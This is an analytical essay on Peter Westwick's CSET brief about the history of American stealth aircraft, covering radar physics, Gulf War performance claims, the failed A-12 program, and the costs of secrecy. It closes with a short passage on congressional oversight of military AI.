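# Peter Westwick's "Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies"

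## What did Westwick study, and what did stealth change?

Stealth is a way of building aircraft that makes them very hard to detect by radar. American engineers developed it in the 1970s, and the US Air Force first used it on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, the historian Peter Westwick (2021) examines how the aircraft were developed and asks what their history can teach governments that want to encourage new technologies, including artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper in March 2021 as an issue brief, a short study for policymakers.

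Westwick, who directs an aerospace history project in California, draws nine lessons from stealth. They concern the strategic consequences of a new technology, shop-floor skill, the influence of established scientific disciplines, competition between firms, the officials who manage research programs, long-term funding, cooperation between government and industry, ideas from abroad, and secrecy. The brief is based on his book *Stealth: The Secret Contest to Invent Invisible Aircraft* (2020), and he refers readers to it for most of his sources. Those sources have gaps because much of the record on stealth is still secret. Mike Hankins, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, writes in *#BookReview* that the lack of unclassified material is the most significant limitation of any book on the subject, including Westwick's. He adds that Westwick conducted many new interviews, which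 offer new insight into familiar events. The interviews also mean that parts of the story depend on what people remember of their own best work.

### Shrinking the radar's reach

Westwick describes how the advantage has shifted between air attack and air defence since the First World War. By the early 1970s, defence was far ahead. Radars could follow aircraft from hundreds of miles away and guide missiles to them. American pilots had faced Soviet-made defences over Vietnam, and in the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 such defences shot down many of Israel's American-made attack aircraft. In 1974 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that in a war in Central Europe air defences would probably keep NATO's aircraft from reaching targets further east.

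A radar sends out radio energy and detects the echo. An object's radar cross-section, expressed in square metres, measures how strongly it reflects that energy back to the receiver. Two aircraft of the same size can have very different cross-sections. A flat plate facing the radar returns a strong echo, but a tilted plate reflects most of the energy in another direction. Stealth designers relied mainly on shape, and they covered the surface with materials that absorb part of the remaining energy.

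How much reduction is enough? The energy from a radar spreads out as it travels, so the amount that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on the return trip and falls with the square again. The strength of the echo is therefore proportional to the cross-section σ divided by the fourth power of the distance. Fix the faintest echo that the receiver can pick out, and the greatest distance at which it can find the aircraft follows:

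$$R_{\max} \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

A smaller cross-section shortens the distance at which a given radar can detect an aircraft. Westwick words this loosely when he writes that the cross-section "varies as the fourth power of the range", since an aircraft's cross-section doesn't change just because it flies closer, but his arithmetic is right. The program's founders wanted to cut the detection distance by a factor of 10. If a radar can detect an ordinary bomber 200 miles away, reducing that to 20 miles requires a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. A tenfold cut in cross-section would reduce the distance only to about 112 miles, and a hundredfold cut to about 63.

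When stealth cuts the range at which radar can detect an aircraft from 200 miles to 20, the defenders' warning of an aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour falls from 24 minutes to less than two and a half. Each radar also covers only a hundredth of its former area, so radars whose coverage once overlapped now leave gaps that a well-briefed pilot can fly through.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, started the stealth program with the Air Force in 1974 and had two aircraft makers, Lockheed and Northrop, compete for the work. Lockheed won the first contest. Its small prototype, Have Blue, flew in December 1977. Both Have Blue aircraft later crashed, but the test results were good enough for the government to approve an operational attack aircraft in November 1978. That aircraft, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and entered service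 in October 1983. Meanwhile, Northrop built one prototype battlefield surveillance aircraft, Tacit Blue, and in 1981 won the contract for a stealth bomber, the B-2, which first flew in 1989.

### A strategy that trailed the aircraft

The people who built stealth knew they had made a technical breakthrough, but they were much less sure what it meant for strategy. Westwick's first lesson is about this uncertainty.

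Between 1973 and 1975, DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency held workshops on the future of conventional weapons. Computers and sensors were getting smaller and cheaper, and the participants saw that weapons accurate enough to hit a chosen target might let the United States stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe without using nuclear weapons. Such weapons would be of little use if the aircraft carrying them could not get through Soviet air defences, so anything that could survive those defences became more valuable. The stealth program was already getting under way while the workshops met, and Westwick does not claim that they produced it.

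Under President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief William Perry turned the idea into policy as an "offset strategy," which used better technology to make up for an adversary's larger numbers. Early in the Cold War, the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. By the 1970s the Soviets had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal, so this first offset no longer worked, and stealth and precision-guided weapons became the second.

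Soviet military theorists combined stealth with precision weapons in a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which they saw as part of a Military-Technical Revolution that overturned existing assumptions about how armies would fight. In the 1990s, Americans adopted much the same concepts as the "Revolution in Military Affairs". Westwick concludes that an adversary may perceive the implications of a technology more clearly than its developer does. His own account supports a slightly narrower claim, because participants in the American workshops had already reached the practical idea that accurate conventional weapons could do jobs then given to nuclear ones. The Soviets added the general theory, and American analysts noticed their alarm and learned from it.

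Those analysts then took the argument further than the armed forces were willing to. A second series of workshops, beginning in 1982, ranked stealth among five high-priority technologies. That year, one analyst argued that the United States had relied on big bombs because it could not count on landing them close to their targets. Now it could, so smaller bombs would be enough, and nuclear weapons had become, in the analyst's words, "both wasteful and irrelevant". When President Reagan announced in 1983 that missile defence would make nuclear weapons obsolete, some strategists answered that stealth and precision weapons were more likely to do so. Their reasoning led to *Discriminate Deterrence*, an official commission's report of January 1988, which held that conventional weapons could take over many missions from nuclear ones.

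Nuclear doctrine hardly changed. The B-2, one of the two aircraft that were supposed to make nuclear weapons unnecessary, was by then well into production as a strategic bomber, and it entered service in support of nuclear deterrence. Westwick thinks the commitment to deterrence, in hardware, organisations and people's thinking, was too entrenched for a new theory to change.

The book and the brief differ in emphasis on whether stealth helped to end the Cold War. Hankins reads the book as arguing that stealth undid the huge Soviet investment in air defence and pushed Moscow into an unsustainable rise in military spending, which contributed to the country's collapse. Hankins finds the idea interesting but far too briefly developed. In the brief, Westwick mentions the arms-race explanation as something that "some observers claim" and points to oil prices, ethnic nationalism, the war in Afghanistan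 and the Solidarity movement in Poland as more immediate causes. The two positions can both be true, since stealth could have contributed to the collapse without being an immediate cause. But in the brief Westwick offers no evidence on Soviet spending and uses the Soviet case to warn against purely technological solutions to geopolitical problems.

### The combat record

Westwick opens the brief with the F-117 attack on Baghdad on the night of 17 January 1991. He writes that Iraq's formidable air defence system "could not detect the F-117s", which decimated their targets without a loss. He presents stealth as a prime example of an emerging technology with decisive results.

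Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked many such claims against wartime records. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the unclassified version of that study, is best known for its findings on the F-117's accuracy. The Pentagon had told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs F-117s dropped had hit their targets. GAO found in the F-117 wing's own database that 535 of 1,677 reported hits either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases the wing had no video and had relied on the pilot's word. One bomb recorded as a hit had landed about 540 feet from its aiming point. The hit rate is about 55 percent if every doubtful hit is excluded and 80 percent if all are counted.

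GAO then asked how often a planned strike released a bomb in the first place. Out of 2,271 planned strikes, a quarter ended with no bomb dropped, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a planned strike hit its target:

$$0.75 \times 0.55 \approx 0.41 \qquad 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$$

In its covering letter, GAO called this range of 41 to 60 percent the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the Pentagon's 80 percent. This comparison overstates the gap because the Pentagon's figure excluded strikes on which no bomb fell. When GAO's figure also excludes those strikes, its range is 55 to 80 percent. GAO also wrote that even the lower range counted as highly effective.

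The claim that Iraq could not detect the F-117 is harder to settle. GAO asked for classified information on how detectable the aircraft had been, but did not get it. As indirect evidence, Air Force officials said that Iraqi gunners had opened fire only after the first bombs exploded. But pilots of non-stealth F-16s and F-15Es reported the same thing, as did an Air Force report on the A-10, which is slow and also not stealthy. Some F-117 pilots also told GAO that the guns had occasionally started firing before they dropped any bombs.

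The perfect survival record is also weaker evidence for stealth than it seems. For the strike aircraft that GAO reviewed, Iraqi fire hit 1.7 aircraft per 1,000 strikes, and fewer than a third of those hit were lost. At that average rate, about three F-117s would have been damaged or destroyed in the roughly 1,700 strikes on which they dropped bombs, with probably no more than one destroyed. The F-117 also flew only at night and at medium altitude, where all aircraft were safer. The non-stealthy F-16 and F-111F each flew at least as many night strikes and also had no losses at night. However, planners decided after the third day that the F-117 was the more effective aircraft for the kinds of targets and defences found in Baghdad, so its record includes some of the hardest assignments of the war.

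Westwick also says that one stealth aircraft could do what had once taken dozens. This claim goes back to a comparison the Air Force gave Congress in April 1991, when it testified that eight F-117s with two refuelling tankers could match 32 conventional bombers with 43 support aircraft. The testimony left out the aircraft that had sometimes jammed Iraqi radar during F-117 strikes. Air Force officials acknowledged that support at the end of 1991, after press reports raised the issue, and GAO later found it described in the F-117 wing's own report on the war. GAO also examined the raids behind the comparison, which targeted a nuclear research site near Baghdad. After the supposedly conclusive F-117 strike on the sixth day, F-117s dropped another 66 bombs on the site over seven more nights.

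The Pentagon disputed GAO's method more than its accuracy figures. It granted that the 41 to 60 percent range corrected "exaggerated information", but called two hits in five "a quantum leap in bombing accuracy". Frederick Frostic, a defence official, called GAO's analysis overly simplistic in a rebuttal reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Study*, a news story on the declassified findings. The Air Force Association, which campaigns for the service, had already replied to a summary of the study in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), pointing out that F-117s flew only 2 percent of the combat sorties yet attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets. It also quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who objected that GAO had averaged all the strikes made between two damage assessments, so that a raid on a heavily defended target early in the war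 counted the same as an easy one later.

Kaminski's objection is a good one against GAO's ranking of aircraft, in which the F-117 did no better than the much cheaper F-16. It does not undermine the hit rate, which GAO calculated from the F-117 wing's own records. The F-117 still reached defended targets at night with unusual efficiency and accuracy, but many other things also went right in the war, and the public data do not support calling the aircraft "decisive."

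Later wars showed the limits of stealth. On 27 March 1999 a Yugoslav battery under Colonel Zoltán Dani shot down an F-117 with an SA-3, a Soviet-designed missile from the 1960s. The aircraft was about eight miles away, and under the fourth-root rule even a tiny cross-section returns a usable echo at a short enough distance. In March 2026 an F-35, a much newer stealth fighter, made an emergency landing after a mission over Iran. According to Associated Press' *U.S. fighter jet makes emergency landing after combat mission over Iran* (2026), CNN reported that Iranian fire was the likely cause, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have badly damaged the jet.

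### What China sees in stealth

Wei and Choi reported in *Iran detected and damaged a US F-35 stealth jet in combat* that Chinese analysts soon took the damage to the F-35 as a sign that infrared and optical sensors can find stealth aircraft. These sensors detect heat and light, which a small radar cross-section does not hide.

Three months later the US Air Force released a study by Major Derek Ecklebe, of its China Aerospace Studies Institute, on how Chinese military writers understand American stealth. It is a useful test of Westwick's point about adversaries. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), Ecklebe finds that Chinese writers treat stealth as a technical problem and overrate technical answers such as low-frequency radar. The sensors are either unproven or limited, for instance in accuracy or resistance to jamming. Ecklebe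 argues that American stealth depends just as much on tactics and on the forces around the aircraft. Ecklebe also suspects Chinese planners of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side is like one's own. They may expect American aircraft to have unreliable engines because Chinese aircraft do.

This supports Westwick's warning that countries interpret the same technology differently, but it is evidence against a general rule that the adversary understands it better. However, Ecklebe's verdict is less clear-cut than it sounds. The view that stealth aircraft succeed on their technical merits alone is close to the one the Air Force gave Congress in 1991, when it left out the jamming support. Ecklebe also warns that China's defences are formidable because they feed data from many kinds of sensor into shared command centres, which suggests that China does not expect a single radar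 to defeat stealth.

A rival's mistaken judgment of stealth can matter as much as an accurate one. Westwick argues that Soviet alarm about stealth added to its strategic effect. Military Times raises the opposite possibility for China, that leaders who believe better sensors have cancelled out American stealth may feel freer to invade Taiwan.

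## How was stealth invented and built?

The US Air Force began funding the research behind stealth in the 1950s, about twenty years before DARPA started its program. The officials who approved the money believed that radar was important in war and that the armed forces would benefit from understanding it better. Nobody expected such a large breakthrough. Westwick makes this long preparation one of his lessons. His lessons about managers, designers and machinists build on it, because all of these people used knowledge from the earlier research.

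### Two decades of radar physics

Theorists at Michigan and Ohio State worked out mathematically how radar waves scatter from solid bodies. They started with shapes simple enough to calculate, such as plates, cylinders and cones. Engineers first applied the theory in the 1960s to re-entry vehicles, the nearly conical missile warheads that fall back through the atmosphere. Aircraft were harder. A physicist could treat one as a collection of simple shapes, but solving the equations for the whole collection was immensely laborious, so the aircraft companies built up their own libraries of computer code to do it.

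Experimenters meanwhile found that small changes in test setup could greatly change the data. The Air Force built special ranges to deal with this, most notably RATSCAT at White Sands Missile Range. Its antennas could illuminate a model aircraft at many frequencies and pick up extremely faint echoes. Designers trying to cut an echo by a factor of 10,000 needed that sensitivity to measure what remained.

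Northrop formed a radar physics group in the early 1960s with its own discretionary money, and ten years later it had a strong team of theorists. NASA and the Air Force had also spent more than a decade working on fly-by-wire, in which a computer adjusts the controls faster than a pilot could. Stealth aircraft needed fly-by-wire because shapes that reflect little radar energy often fly badly.

Lockheed probably could not have flown a prototype in 1977 without all this, so the history is good evidence that long investment was necessary. It is a poorer guide to what a government should fund. Westwick lists rail guns, directed-energy weapons and space-strike weapons among the technologies that have been in development for decades and whose arrival enthusiasts have often oversold. Those fields also had long-term funding. An official in 1960 had no obvious way to know that radar scattering would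 prove useful and some other esoteric subject would not.

### Managers who could read the physics

The first push for a stealth aircraft came not from generals or pilots but from technical managers in DARPA, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. They understood the science and could explain to their superiors how it might affect strategy. The Cold War had brought many such people into the Pentagon. The Air Force sent young officers to graduate school, including Lew Allen, who earned a doctorate in nuclear physics in the early 1950s and was the service's chief of staff 25 years later. Defense Secretary Harold Brown was also a physicist. Senior officials with this background were inclined to back the technical managers below them.

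Westwick also warns that leaders who rely on scientists and engineers may neglect political solutions such as arms control, because scientists and engineers naturally offer technical ones. He gives no example of this from the stealth program, so the warning is plausible but untested.

Neil Kacena, an Air Force colonel who had worked in the service's directorate of special programs, took a much less flattering view of the same events. In *Stealth* (Kacena, 1995), a paper for the Air War College, he describes a "seemingly unplanned convergence" of basic research, a well-understood need, supporting technologies and the right entrepreneur. The Air Force already countered enemy radar by sending strike aircraft in large packages with supporting aircraft, and no systematic process led it to choose stealth instead. Kacena calls the way America selects military technology a "non-process" that sometimes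 succeeds.

Westwick and Kacena disagree mainly about what to conclude from the events, and one success can't show which of them is right. If Westwick is, a government can get more breakthroughs by hiring technically trained managers and giving them freedom. In Kacena's view, the managers of 1974 were good but also lucky, so hiring more people like them would guarantee little.

### Two answers to one problem

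Inside the companies, the radar physicists had to contend with aeronautical engineers. Lockheed gave the work to the Skunk Works, its semi-independent division for secret aircraft. The division's founder, Kelly Johnson, insisted that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape, and that attitude had already blocked earlier attempts at stealth in the company. Lockheed's managers overcame the resistance only by putting radar experts explicitly in charge. Northrop gave its aerodynamicists a stronger voice. Its first design was a compromise between flying well and reflecting little radar, and it lost the contest that led to the F-117.

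Westwick concludes that established disciplines create friction, which managers must watch so that it does not block new technologies. The contest for the B-2 bomber complicates that conclusion. Northrop's aerodynamicists preferred curved surfaces, while Lockheed's F-117 consisted of flat panels and looked, in Westwick's phrase, "like flying origami". The curves had hurt Northrop in the first contest, but they helped it win the B-2, because a strategic bomber has to fly very long distances and so needs aerodynamic efficiency much more than a small attack aircraft does. The aerodynamicists' preference had real value, and anyone who had concluded otherwise from the first contest would have been wrong about the second.

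DARPA and the Air Force encouraged Lockheed and Northrop to compete from the start, which kept both companies' approaches to stealth in development. Northrop's John Cashen joked that his enemy was Lockheed's Skunk Works rather than the Soviet Union. After Northrop lost, the government gave it the smaller Tacit Blue contract. Paying two companies to solve the same problem is expensive, but Westwick points out that both superpowers accepted such duplication in their nuclear weapons programs.

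According to Westwick, officials kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams strictly apart, with one exception. Lockheed's designers considered a flying wing, an aircraft with no separate fuselage, for what became Tacit Blue. DARPA's managers gave that program to Northrop but liked Lockheed's idea, and they hinted to Northrop's team that it should consider a flying wing. Northrop chose another layout for Tacit Blue but remembered the suggestion and used it on the B-2, whose contract it won over Lockheed.

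The separation may have been less strict than that. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, describes unclassified work in which Northrop explained how diffraction theory could help reduce an aircraft's radar return. The Air Force made this work available to Lockheed, probably through a library for bidders. If so, each company benefited from the other's work, which government officials passed between them.

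Westwick treats the flying-wing episode as an example of the "subtle discretion" that good program managers need. It certainly helped the B-2. But he doesn't consider what would happen if officials regularly passed one company's best ideas to a rival. Companies that expected this would have a reason to keep those ideas to themselves.

### Trust, money and the shop floor

Government officials and contractors both praised their teamwork on the program. Both groups were trained as engineers and respected each other's competence, so they could often settle things by talking instead of writing memos, which saved time and money. This evidence comes largely from the participants, who had reason to remember a successful project fondly. But Northrop's engineers also complained that government auditors distracted them from difficult technical problems on the B-2, and politicians criticized the aircraft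 for being late and over budget.

Private companies were also reluctant to risk their own money. Lockheed's stealth work nearly ended when managers of the Skunk Works, the division famous for daring projects, judged it too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment. A manager in Lockheed's general aircraft division paid for it from discretionary funds. Westwick uses the story to show why public money is necessary, though in this case the money came from inside the company. The story fits Kacena's account at least as well, because a manager elsewhere in the firm could fund the work without asking permission after the Skunk Works refused.

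Once the designers had a shape, workers had to build it to tolerances that nobody had achieved on an aircraft before. They had to decide whether to cast, machine or form the F-117's panels and the B-2's complicated curves, and how to keep the surface structurally sound. The radar-absorbing materials were even harder to work with, because many changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. A Lockheed shop-floor manager told Westwick that they seemed to have a metabolism. Lockheed and Northrop each put designers and production staff in the same facility, so a machinist could tell a designer directly that a part was impossible or too expensive to make. On the B-2, however, secrecy rules put a barrier between the two groups.

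Westwick thinks this kind of skill is a large part of why other countries have struggled to copy stealth. Kelly Johnson said the Soviets could not have built the SR-71, an earlier Lockheed aircraft, even with the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, generalize this, arguing that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Scholars of international relations usually assume the opposite, that a rising power has what Gilli and Gilli call an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what the leader has paid to invent. Imperial Germany could build a battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to bring its fighters up to American standards. When one critic objected that China was ahead of every country except the United States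 in stealth, Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread remarkably little, given that the underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century.

According to DARPA, China's first stealth aircraft flew in 2011 and entered service in 2018. The F-117 had first flown thirty years earlier and entered service about thirty-five years earlier. China has moved fast since then. 19FortyFive's *The Air Force's Worst Fear* cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that China could have roughly 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, and a report that output is approaching 120 a year. TWZ's *How Many J-20 Stealth Fighters Does China Actually Have* reports that the J-20 has also moved beyond its early Russian-supplied engines and gained a two-seat version, a novelty for a stealth fighter.

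The J-20's production figures suggest that the difficulty of manufacturing stealth aircraft delays a rival without stopping it. Once a country's factories have learned to build such an aircraft, they can use the same skill to build many. The J-20 may still be less stealthy than its American counterparts, since production figures do not measure its radar cross-section.

### The stealth aircraft that never flew

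Westwick describes a program that worked, so he can show that certain conditions were present when stealth succeeded, but not that they were enough. A failed program might have had them too, and the US Navy ran a failed program at almost the same time.

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft that would fly from carriers. Two teams competed for three years. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract, beating a team that included Northrop, which was then building the B-2. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contractors would deliver eight test aircraft for a target price of $4.38 billion, with a first flight in June 1990. They would share any overrun with the government up to a ceiling of $4.78 billion and pay everything above it.

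Several of Westwick's conditions were in place. Experienced defence companies had faced real competition from each other. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, was an aviation engineer with three advanced degrees and had run the program since 1986. The government could learn from thirty years of radar research and two stealth aircraft.

The A-12's contractors were much less prepared. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), which draws on an official inquiry by the Navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, reports that they had too little experience with the advanced composite materials the aircraft needed. They allowed nine months to go from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. Workers in Fort Worth and St. Louis were to build sections and ship them to Tulsa for final assembly, whereas Lockheed's designers and machinists had argued over parts in a single facility.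 Drawings came late, then tools, then parts. The two partners were also competing to build a new Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst said they were unwilling to share technology that could have helped the A-12.

The cost figures showed the trouble early. Analysts track such contracts with a cost performance index, which divides the budgeted cost of the work completed by what that work actually cost. By late 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71, so each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. A rough projection divides the contract's target cost of $3.98 billion by the index:

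$$\frac{3.98}{0.71} \approx 5.6 \text{ billion dollars}$$

That is more than $800 million above the ceiling, even if the work got no less efficient. The Navy's own program office expected efficiency to get much worse and estimated the total, including the government's costs, at $8.4 billion. The Pentagon's independent cost group estimated $10.6 billion.

In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst warned of an overrun of about $200 million, but Elberfeld reported a lower figure to superiors. In October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected $500 million. The following March another analyst, Gaylord Christle, first saw the program's classified cost reports and within two days projected at least $1 billion. John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, thought of Christle as a "new kid on the block" and did not press the point. In April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program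 was on course. On 31 May the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors announced that they would miss the first flight, exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb and fail to meet some specifications.

Beach's inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed all this if officials had operated them properly. But the contractors had an incentive not to reveal an overrun, because the government paid them as work progressed and would have paid them less if anyone had forecast one. The two partners were supposed to split profits and losses equally, yet for the same quarter General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. Elberfeld had technical training and, by Beach's account, had repeatedly told superiors about major challenges. But when the contractors admitted to Elberfeld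 in May that they would probably exceed the ceiling, an admiral decided not to tell the Navy's acquisition chief, and Elberfeld did not speak up at the crucial meeting.

The A-12's managers also passed information by word of mouth instead of in writing, a practice close to what Westwick admires in the F-117 and B-2 programs. Talking is quicker than writing memos when people trust each other and know the work well. But in a program as secret as the A-12, it also made it easier for bad news to get lost. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program never sent Navy headquarters a particular standard performance report because the computer that prepared it was in a building without security clearance.

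Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money, and on 7 January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract. The aircraft was about 8,000 pounds overweight and had never flown. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in the case, published by FindLaw, the contractors had spent $3.88 billion, of which the government had paid $2.68 billion.

The companies sued, arguing that the government knew how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft but had failed to share that knowledge with them. The courts never decided whether this was true, because a trial would have exposed military secrets, and the Supreme Court left both sides with the money they had. If the companies were right, they lacked the kind of help that Northrop got when DARPA's managers hinted at a flying wing.

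The A-12 shows that competition, established contractors and a technically trained manager do not guarantee a stealth aircraft. It also seems to strengthen two of Westwick's other lessons, on long experience with the materials and close contact between design and production, because these are what the contractors most obviously lacked. But the A-12 differed from the F-117 in other ways. Officials quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed the fixed-price contract, which left no room for the surprises that come with new technology, and none of Westwick's nine lessons concerns the form of a contract.

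The B-2 had nearly all of Westwick's conditions and worked as an aircraft, but it missed its original budget and production target. The Air Force planned to buy 132 and ended up with 21. The program cost about $45 billion. That was more than $2 billion per bomber, partly because development costs were spread over less than a sixth of the planned fleet.

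## How did openness and secrecy each help and harm the program?

One of the main ideas in American stealth came from the Soviet Union. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to calculate how the edges of an object scatter radar waves. He published the work openly in Russian, the US Air Force translated it, and American engineers used it to design aircraft that Soviet radar would struggle to find. Westwick bases his lesson about foreign ideas on this episode. The United States also wanted to keep its rivals from learning anything from it, and his lesson about secrecy concerns that aim.

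### A Soviet theory in American aircraft

When a radar wave hits a metal surface, it drives electric currents there, and those currents send out the echo. The standard approximation, called physical optics, treats each point facing the radar as part of an endless flat sheet. That works well in the middle of a large panel and badly near an edge, where the sheet stops. Ufimtsev's "physical theory of diffraction" adds a correction to the surface current J:

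$$J = J_{\text{sheet}} + J_{\text{edge}}$$

The edge term matters little on an ordinary aircraft because much stronger echoes from the flat and rounded surfaces mask it. Once stealth designers had tilted those surfaces away from the radar, a good part of the remaining echo came from the edges, so they had to calculate it too. Collier (2026) explains in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that the theory let engineers shape an aircraft to send both edge scattering and ordinary reflections away from the receiver.

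Accounts differ on which company made more use of Ufimtsev's theory. Westwick writes that both American teams used it, "especially at Northrop". Collier relies on Kenneth Mitzner, a former Northrop engineer who recalled working from English translations of Soviet journals, and writes that the resulting work passed from Northrop to Lockheed. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works during the program, gave the credit in a memoir to a Lockheed mathematician who had spotted Ufimtsev's paper. Mitzner and Rich were each recalling their own company's success, so neither can settle the question.

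When the Soviet Union let Ufimtsev publish his theory, it gave the United States a useful tool that the Soviets weren't using themselves. Ufimtsev's institute tried applying the theory to aircraft, but the Soviet military showed no interest. Keeping the theory secret might have slowed Northrop down, but it would not have produced a Soviet stealth aircraft.

Westwick concludes that the United States should keep encouraging scientific communication across borders. The episode most directly supports the cheaper policy of paying translators and employing engineers who will read the translations, since the Americans could benefit from Ufimtsev's paper without publishing anything themselves. But Ufimtsev had been following unclassified American research on scattering, so his theory owed something to earlier American openness.

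### What secrecy cost and what it bought

The stealth program started at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. The Pentagon later made it a special access program, which restricts access more tightly than Top Secret does. Westwick dates the change to 1976 and Collier to 1977. Collier says William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, insisted on the strictest classification, partly at the urging of the National Security Agency. The later date fits Perry's role better, because he served under President Carter, who took office in January 1977.

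Under Pentagon rules, research was generally supposed to stay unclassified unless it was an unusually significant breakthrough unknown to other nations. Much of the research behind stealth did not meet that standard. The scattering theory and the work on fly-by-wire controls were public, and the secret was that someone had combined them into a working aircraft.

Keeping that secret was expensive. Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the company paid someone who could not yet work on stealth. Companies also had to guard buildings and track every classified document. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. If it added the same share across the whole program, which cost about $45 billion, secrecy cost around $6 billion. That figure leaves out the strain on employees,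 who learned to watch everything they said. One retired engineer told of having "spent forty years trying to be a gray face." It also leaves out the harm to the work when people who needed to talk to each other could not, such as the B-2's designers and the machinists building it.

Westwick also credits secrecy for the program's speed. Secrecy protected small teams from their own companies' bureaucracies and from government auditors, and for years it kept Congress from questioning the budget. Lockheed flew its first prototype 20 months after signing the contract and the F-117 after 31 months.

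Those times are impressive, but it is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to them. Collier writes that the B-2 was under even stricter secrecy than the F-117, and it took about eight years from contract to first flight. The B-2 was much bigger and more difficult to build, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it does show that keeping auditors away does not make a program fast. In the Navy's A-12 program, secrecy made bad news less likely to get through. The F-117 probably gained from secrecy because its team was small and already knew how to do the work.

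### Leaks that helped

The Soviets knew about stealth by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, from reading *Aviation Week* and other American trade magazines. Westwick counts this as a failure of secrecy, but by his own dates it happened before the Pentagon imposed the strictest classification. The stricter controls came too late to hide the program's existence, but they protected its details fairly well. The government did not admit to having the F-117 until November 1988, five years after the aircraft entered service.

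The Central Intelligence Agency did not entirely mind the leaks, because press reports mixed facts with fantasy. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to 0.000001. By the fourth-root rule, the two figures imply detection ranges that differ by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{5}{0.000001}\right)^{1/4} \approx 47$$

The same radar could detect the aircraft at 200 miles under the first estimate, but only at about four miles under the second. Estimates that far apart would have been of little use to a Soviet planner.

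Another reason to disclose some information was that a weapon can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. President Reagan's science adviser said that "there's no deterrence in a black program", black meaning secret. When Defense Secretary Harold Brown disclosed the existence of stealth in 1980, he said that "the potential already has the effect." For deterrence, the Soviets needed to know that such aircraft existed and probably worked, and the Americans could reveal that much while hiding anything that would help an air defence crew find one. Westwick does not show that the disclosure changed any Soviet decision about war, though it did contribute to the Soviet theory of a military revolution.

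### Eight members of Congress

For years the executive branch told only a handful of legislators about stealth. Collier puts the number at eight, from the armed services and defence appropriations committees. These legislators had to persuade colleagues to vote for money without saying what it was for.

This became harder to sustain as the B-2's costs rose. Senator John Glenn warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that refusing to declassify the cost figures was "eroding congressional support for the program." Journalists were also investigating the secret budget. In 1986 Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, asked Weinberger for the most basic numbers, and he released some of them. Congress then used the defence authorization act for 1988 and 1989 to keep certain features of the B-2 classified but require the defence secretary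 to release other information about it. According to Collier, the reporting duties that Congress created for special access programs are still law.

Collier takes this as evidence that a democracy can oversee a secret program without exposing it. The B-2 partly supports that view, because Congress got the program's cost figures and no one has shown that the figures helped the Soviets. But Congress got them about five years after Northrop won the contract, when much of the money was already committed. The new reporting law also didn't ensure accurate reports, since it was already in place when Congress received an inaccurate report in 1990 that the A-12 was on course.

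Collier wants similar oversight for military AI. The Pentagon has asked for $58.5 billion for AI and linked command systems in the 2027 budget year. Some of that work, like the early stages of its image-analysis program Project Maven, begins in secret, and Collier finds gaps in the law on how the government buys and uses AI. He grants that the argument over the B-2 was mostly about cost, while the one over AI is mostly about the morality of letting software help choose targets. That difference makes the stealth precedent weaker than he allows. Congress could learn a lot about the B-2 from its price and schedule, but to learn how often a targeting system mistakes a school for a barracks, legislators would have to ask for test results and records of use.

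### High walls around narrow areas

Westwick's advice on secrecy comes from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was considering tighter controls on research because it feared that the Soviets were benefiting from American science. A panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University studied the question, and the National Academies published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982. Westwick quotes the panel as urging the government to "build high walls around narrow areas that are clearly defined", but his endnote cites Corson's article *What price security?* (1983), published a few months after the report.

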